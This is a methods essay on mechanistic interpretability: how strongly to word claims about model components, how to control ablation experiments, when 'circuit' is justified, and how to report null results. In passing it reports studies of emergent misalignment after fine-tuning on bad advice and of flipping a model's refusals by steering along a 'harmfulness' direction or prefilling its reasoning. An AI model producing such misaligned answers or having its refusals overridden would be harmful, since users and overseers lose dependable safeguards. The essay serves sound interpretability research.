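Huang ranks claims about components on five levels, from correlation, the lowest, to mechanistic role, the highest. Claims about the copying heads in GPT-2 small reach only the third level, because the evidence that the heads' effect was specific to copying weakened on the rerun. For each level, the table gives a result that would support the claim and suitable wording for it.

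| Claim | Result that supports it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The component's activation differs between prompts with and without the behaviour | "is associated with" |
| Decodability | A probe trained on the component's activations predicts the behaviour on held-out prompts | "carries information about" |
| Intervention effect | On held-out prompts, ablating the component reduces the behaviour more than ablating matched random components does | "is involved in" |
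| Specific causal contribution | The ablation also harms the behaviour more than it harms comparable behaviours, by a margin that random components do not match | "contributes specifically to" |
| Mechanistic role | Experiments confirm what the component reads, what it computes and which later components use the result | "does this, in this way" |

A component that correlates strongly with a concept may have almost no causal effect on the model's behaviour. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examined the directions along which moral content varies inside a model. One direction had both the largest variance and the closest alignment with harm, but patching it alone transferred only about 1% of the full patch's effect on refusal and 5% of its effect on moral judgement. These estimates come from 23 pairs of prompts and have no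 uncertainty intervals.

Testing random interventions of the same size can undermine an apparent intervention effect. Reblitz-Richardson first found that pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a "harmfulness" direction switched 23% of its replies from refusing to complying or vice versa. In a later test that included 20 random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction switched none of 100 replies, while random directions switched many borderline ones.

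An ablation's effect can be significant for one behaviour and not for another without being specific to the first. Suppose an ablation removes six of 12 occurrences of deception (p = 0.031) and three of six occurrences of flattery (p = 0.25). It halves both, and the p-values differ only because deception occurred more often. Reblitz-Richardson recommends comparing the two proportional effects directly, with an interval on the difference.

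Even a large, well-controlled effect may not be specific to the behaviour being studied. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* describes removing a small subspace from a model's activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random subspace of the same size changed nothing. But the model also failed to learn the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the subspace was not specific to the wider misalignment.

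Huang asks for further evidence to support claims of a mechanistic role, such as activation patching and tests of how the effect depends on the input. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) give a good example from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers traced this to groups of internal features for Dallas, Texas and naming a capital. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the capital features largely unchanged. Replacing the Texas features with California ones made the model answer "Sacramento". Ablation alone could have shown that the model stopped saying "Austin", but the replacement tested a prediction about what it would say instead.

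### Why a list of layers is not a circuit

A circuit claim belongs on the top rung, since it says how several connected components produce the behaviour together.

A list of the layers with the largest ablation effects does not show which components and connections within those layers matter, or how the signal enters and leaves them. In a model with 32 heads and one MLP block per layer, three layers contain 99 components and nearly 3,400 possible connections among them.

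Suppose ablating either layer 14 or layer 17 alone removes the behaviour from 11 of 12 prompts. Layer 14 might detect a cue and pass it to layer 17, which then raises the logit of the answer. Or both layers might raise that logit separately, and the behaviour might need both contributions. The two ablations would give the same result in both cases. To distinguish them, the researcher could block only the connection from layer 14 to layer 17, which would remove the behaviour in the first case and leave it intact in the second.

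Finding the connection would not show what information passes along it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides reverse engineering into breaking a network into parts, describing what the parts do, and testing the descriptions. A researcher who has only a list of layers has not yet described what they do, so there is no description to test.

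### Strict and looser uses of "circuit"

On the strict view, researchers should reserve "circuit" for a mechanism that has passed tests of this kind. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats the causal effect of a small set, the rejection of a null hypothesis and reuse in other settings as separate claims. It states that rejecting its null hypothesis does not show that a set is minimal or unique. Uniqueness needs its own test, because Jiang and Zhang found a second, largely different set of heads whose ablation also had a large effect.

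The drawback is that few published circuits would qualify. Both GPT-2 circuits that Shi and colleagues tested failed all of their strict tests, and one is the field's standard example.

Other researchers use the word for any small set of components that a task depends on. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) applies it to four attention heads in a model's first layer. At one point in training, ablating them lowered the score on the target task from 0.98 to 0.40 but raised the model's general prediction loss only from 3.47 to 3.57. Ablating four other heads from that layer left the task score at 0.98. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar evidence to describe capabilities as localised. In five model variants, ablating the top five heads for a task substantially harmed performance on that task but left general language ability largely intact.

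This is good evidence of a specific causal contribution, and it is enough to plan the next experiment. But calling the heads a "circuit" also suggests that researchers know how they work together. "Four heads that the task depends on" describes the finding without suggesting this, so researchers lose little by following the strict view here.

### Editing a behaviour without a circuit

Many researchers want to change a behaviour more than they want to explain it. For that purpose, if an intervention works, they don't need to claim that they have found the circuit that produces the behaviour.

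*When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?* (Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studies a fault in Google's Gemma 4 models. When asked for a long list, such as the 88 constellations, the models sometimes repeat one entry until they run out of space. The researchers recorded a looping answer, zeroed the attention or MLP output of each layer in turn, and measured the change in the probability of the next repeated token.

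In the E2B model, single-token ablation had the strongest effect in layers 13 to 15, but when the researchers edited weights and generated whole answers, the best edits were in layers 10 and 12. The researchers suggest that single-token ablation finds where the model selects the repeated token, while preventing a loop may require a change in an earlier layer.

The edits reduced loops from 46 to 12 in 384 answers to six held-out prompts, although four of these were paraphrases of prompts used to develop the edits. Lazaridis and colleagues also tried five random edits per model, matched in layer, type and size. In the E4B model, the chosen edit beat all five, both with and without a reasoning phase before the answer. It did not beat all five in the 26B model, and the 31B model without reasoning produced too few loops to reduce. Five draws are also too few for a significant result. The researchers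 treat the ablation rankings as a source of candidates and do not claim to have found a loop circuit. The rankings were also unstable, as the strongest layer across six recorded loops per model never matched the one they had originally selected.

A pragmatic claim still needs testing on held-out prompts and a check for side effects. Changing one neuron in E2B removed all 13 loops from the 128 answers used to choose that neuron. On 96 new answers, the same change removed five loops and introduced three (p = 0.73). A two-neuron version cut loops from six to one, but the share of required list items the model supplied fell from about 80% to 70%.

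Earlier research had already found a mismatch between the best place to find a behaviour and the best place to edit it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. They located each fact by causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence, then restores the original activations at one place at a time to see which restoration brings back the right answer. They then edited one MLP layer to make the model give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the edits' success, and adding the tracing result raised this to only 94.8%.

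A ceiling effect may partly explain the weak link between causal tracing results and editing success. Edits scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues found the same weak link with other editing methods and models. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble causal tracing, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still mattered much more.

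Whether an edit succeeds is therefore weak evidence about whether a localisation is correct. An edit also may not be the best remedy. For Qwen3.5-4B, Lazaridis and colleagues compared a 100-neuron edit with a form of preference training that does not require localisation. By one detector, the edit reduced looping answers from 181 to 104 out of 400. The training reduced them to zero, but longer training badly damaged the model's other abilities.

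### What a null result can mean

A flat ablation result usually does not establish that a behaviour is spread out, let alone that it has no circuit, though it is sometimes offered as evidence of either. Often it shows only that the experiment could not have detected an effect.

Researchers can make that statement only if the minimum detectable effect is larger than any plausible one, or if a positive control, a test for an effect that should be there, fails. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) ablated directions calculated to damage the prediction of particular words. Its test detected the damage every time in layer 8 of Pythia-160m. In layer 8 of Pythia-410m, it detected damage in only 7% of cases, mostly because the ablations did not have their intended effect. A null result from that layer would be almost no evidence about the model.

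A measure that cannot register small changes can give a result of exactly zero even when the intervention had a small effect. In *What Would Falsify It?*, an intervention left the output of Qwen3-8B unchanged in 2,975 of 2,988 cases. The paper explains that the intervention was rarely strong enough to change the top-ranked token, and does not treat the zeros as evidence of equivalence.

To claim that an effect is absent or small, a researcher needs a confidence bound or an equivalence test. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, and checks whether the data rule out effects that large. The usual equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, one in each direction. At the 5% level, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin. If only a reduction matters, one of the two tests is enough.

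Suppose the model shows a behaviour on 12 of 200 prompts, with stable decoding, and the researcher chooses layer 14 and a margin of one half in advance. Ablating the layer removes the behaviour from one of the 12 prompts and doesn't make it appear on any others. The 95% upper bound on the share removed is then 34%, which rules out a halving. If ablation had removed the behaviour from five of the prompts instead, the result would still not be significant (p = 0.063), but the bound would be 68%. Researchers might report "no significant effect" in both cases, although only the first is evidence against a halving.

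To claim that no layer halves the behaviour, all 32 layers must pass this test, with at most two disappearances each. The researcher doesn't need a Bonferroni correction, because the claim can be wrong only if a layer that does halve the behaviour passes its own test, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

The bound is much looser if the model samples its answers at random. Twelve occurrences before ablation and 12 after would be compatible with a fall of up to 3.9 percentage points, about two-thirds of the baseline. The bound also applies only to the intervention tested. Reblitz-Richardson prefilled a model's reasoning with arguments that a request was harmless, which reversed none of seven refusals. In a later series of prefills graded by strength, the strong version reversed six of ten.

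Researchers need positive evidence to claim that a behaviour is spread over many components. Single ablations should each have little effect, while ablating a larger group should remove the behaviour without ruining ordinary text. Ablating random groups of the same size then shows whether the behaviour depends on that group or on most of the model. Lazaridis and colleagues had some evidence of redundancy in E2B. Zeroing the three neurons that most promoted loops cut the number of looping answers from 13 to four, and the remaining four looped on different constellations, so other neurons could evidently sustain the looping. Without such a joint effect, single ablations that change nothing support very little, and Agarwal and colleagues rightly called their comparison of single and joint ablations vacuous for Phi-4.

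A null ablation result cannot show that a behaviour has no circuit. The whole model is itself a circuit that produces the behaviour, so the claim can only mean that no small circuit does. A model with 32 layers of 33 components has more than 10²³ possible sets of ten components, and a layer sweep tests only 32 sets. Components may also compensate for one another, or be the wrong units to study. Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks do not naturally divide into neurons, heads or layers, and that a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. A mechanism could therefore consist of a few units of some other kind and still look diffuse in a layer sweep. A researcher can report only that a specified search, over specified units, found no circuit below a certain size that reproduced the behaviour.

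### From baseline check to wording

The following order keeps the wording tied to the evidence.

1. Run the intact model twice and have people check some of the grader's verdicts. This gives the baseline, the floor and the number of random flips.
2. Calculate the minimum detectable effect for the planned number of tests. If even complete removal would not be significant, raise the baseline or use a graded score before going further.
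3. Check that the ablation changes something it ought to change. If it does not, report that the experiment could not have detected an effect.
4. Choose candidates on one set of prompts. Ablate them on a held-out set, along with at least 19 matched random sets and preferably 100 or more.
5. If the candidates have no more effect than the random sets, calculate the largest reduction that the data allow. Report that bound if it falls inside a margin named in advance, and otherwise call the result inconclusive.
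6. If the candidates have a larger effect, say that they are involved in the behaviour. Say that they contribute specifically only after testing comparable behaviours.
7. Use "circuit" only after testing the connections, the set's ability to reproduce the behaviour by itself, and an account of what its parts compute.

The calculation in step 2 can prevent a wasted run. Reblitz-Richardson got erratic results when patching Llama's refusals and considered repeating the experiment with more prompts. Existing data showed that no feasible number of prompts would help, because the model was refusing 83% to 100% of the requests to begin with. The same patch had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgements, which showed that the patch itself worked.

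The next table applies the procedure to possible results from the 12-in-200 example, again with stable decoding and no new appearances.

| Result | Model sentence |
|---|---|
| In a sweep of 32 layers, none passes the corrected threshold | "The behaviour occurred on 12 of 200 prompts. The sweep had 80% power only for reductions of at least 93%, so it could have missed a layer that accounts for half of the behaviour." |
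| Ablating layer 14, named in advance, removes one occurrence | "Ablating layer 14 removed the behaviour from 1 of 12 prompts, which rules out a reduction of more than 34% (one-sided 95% bound)." |
| Layers 10 to 17, named in advance, each remove at most two occurrences, but together remove 11 and leave ordinary text intact | "No layer from 10 to 17 removed more than 2 of the 12 occurrences alone, but together they removed 11, more than any of 99 random sets of eight (p = 0.01). The behaviour appears to be spread over these layers." |
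| Layers 14 and 17, chosen on other prompts, together remove ten occurrences | "Layers 14 and 17 are involved in the behaviour on these prompts. Ablating both reduced it from 12 of 200 held-out prompts to 2, and none of 99 random pairs had as large an effect (p = 0.01)." |
| Several layer sweeps find no candidate that survives a held-out test | "Ablating single layers did not localise the behaviour. These tests did not cover heads, neurons or combinations of layers, and do not show that the model has no circuit for it." |

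None of these results justifies claiming to have found a circuit, and 12 occurrences of the behaviour are too few to test a proposed circuit properly. Suppose the researcher kept the proposed circuit, ablated everything else, and found the behaviour on nine of the 12 prompts. The circuit would retain an estimated 75% of the behaviour, with a 95% confidence interval from 43% to 95%.

### The cost of careful wording

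Careful wording may make results harder to publish, because "involved in deception on these prompts" sounds less important than "the deception circuit". An inconclusive null result sounds less important still. But the literature becomes misleading if researchers leave these results out.

Suppose ablating a layer halves a behaviour, and many teams each run the 32-layer sweep with 12 occurrences of the behaviour. A team's result passes the corrected threshold only if at least 11 occurrences disappear. If only the teams whose results pass publish them, every published estimate of the reduction will be 92% or more, even though the true reduction is 50%.

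Reported null results can also become significant when pooled. If two teams each see six of 12 occurrences disappear and no new ones appear, neither result passes the corrected threshold of 0.0016 (p = 0.031 for each), but the combined 12 disappearances do (p = 0.0005). The results can be pooled this way only if both teams publish counts for every layer.

Jiang and Zhang predicted that at least three of four existing measures would largely agree with their own method about which units handle boundary tokens, with an overlap above 0.4. The overlap was 0.07 to 0.15, barely above chance in some cases. They reported this failed prediction, and so warned other researchers that the units they find will depend largely on the measure they choose.

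Localising a behaviour requires further tests even when an ablation has a significant effect. Significance depends heavily on the amount of data. With 10,000 occurrences and perfectly stable decoding, an ablation that removed six of them and added none would be significant, but it would reduce the behaviour by only 0.06%. Larger effects can mislead too. In OLMoE, ablating heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy on the greater-than task by six points, more than ablating the heads Xu had selected for that task. Li and Subramani found that ablating another task's circuit often harmed performance on a task about as much as ablating the task's own circuit. A significant effect shows that the model uses a component for the behaviour, but the model may rely equally on many other components, and it may use the same component just as much for many other tasks.

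### Reporting how often a method fails

Readers also need to know how many attempts researchers made to get their published successes. Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another, gave them satisfying insight for "about a quarter" of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In their study of rhyming, they found features for planned words in about half of the poems. They could not tell whether the model had not planned the others or had planned them in a way their tools missed.

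The quarter is rough, and "satisfying" is a matter of judgement. But the figure gives readers a success rate, which few papers on circuits provide. Researchers could give firmer rates for ablation studies by stating how many behaviours, prompt sets and kinds of ablation they tried, and how many candidate sets passed the held-out test.

Such counts still leave out the effects the method missed. Reblitz-Richardson lists six measurement failures that checks exposed, and acknowledges that the list cannot show how many others went unnoticed. Positive controls can help estimate the miss rate because the researcher knows how many effects there were to find.
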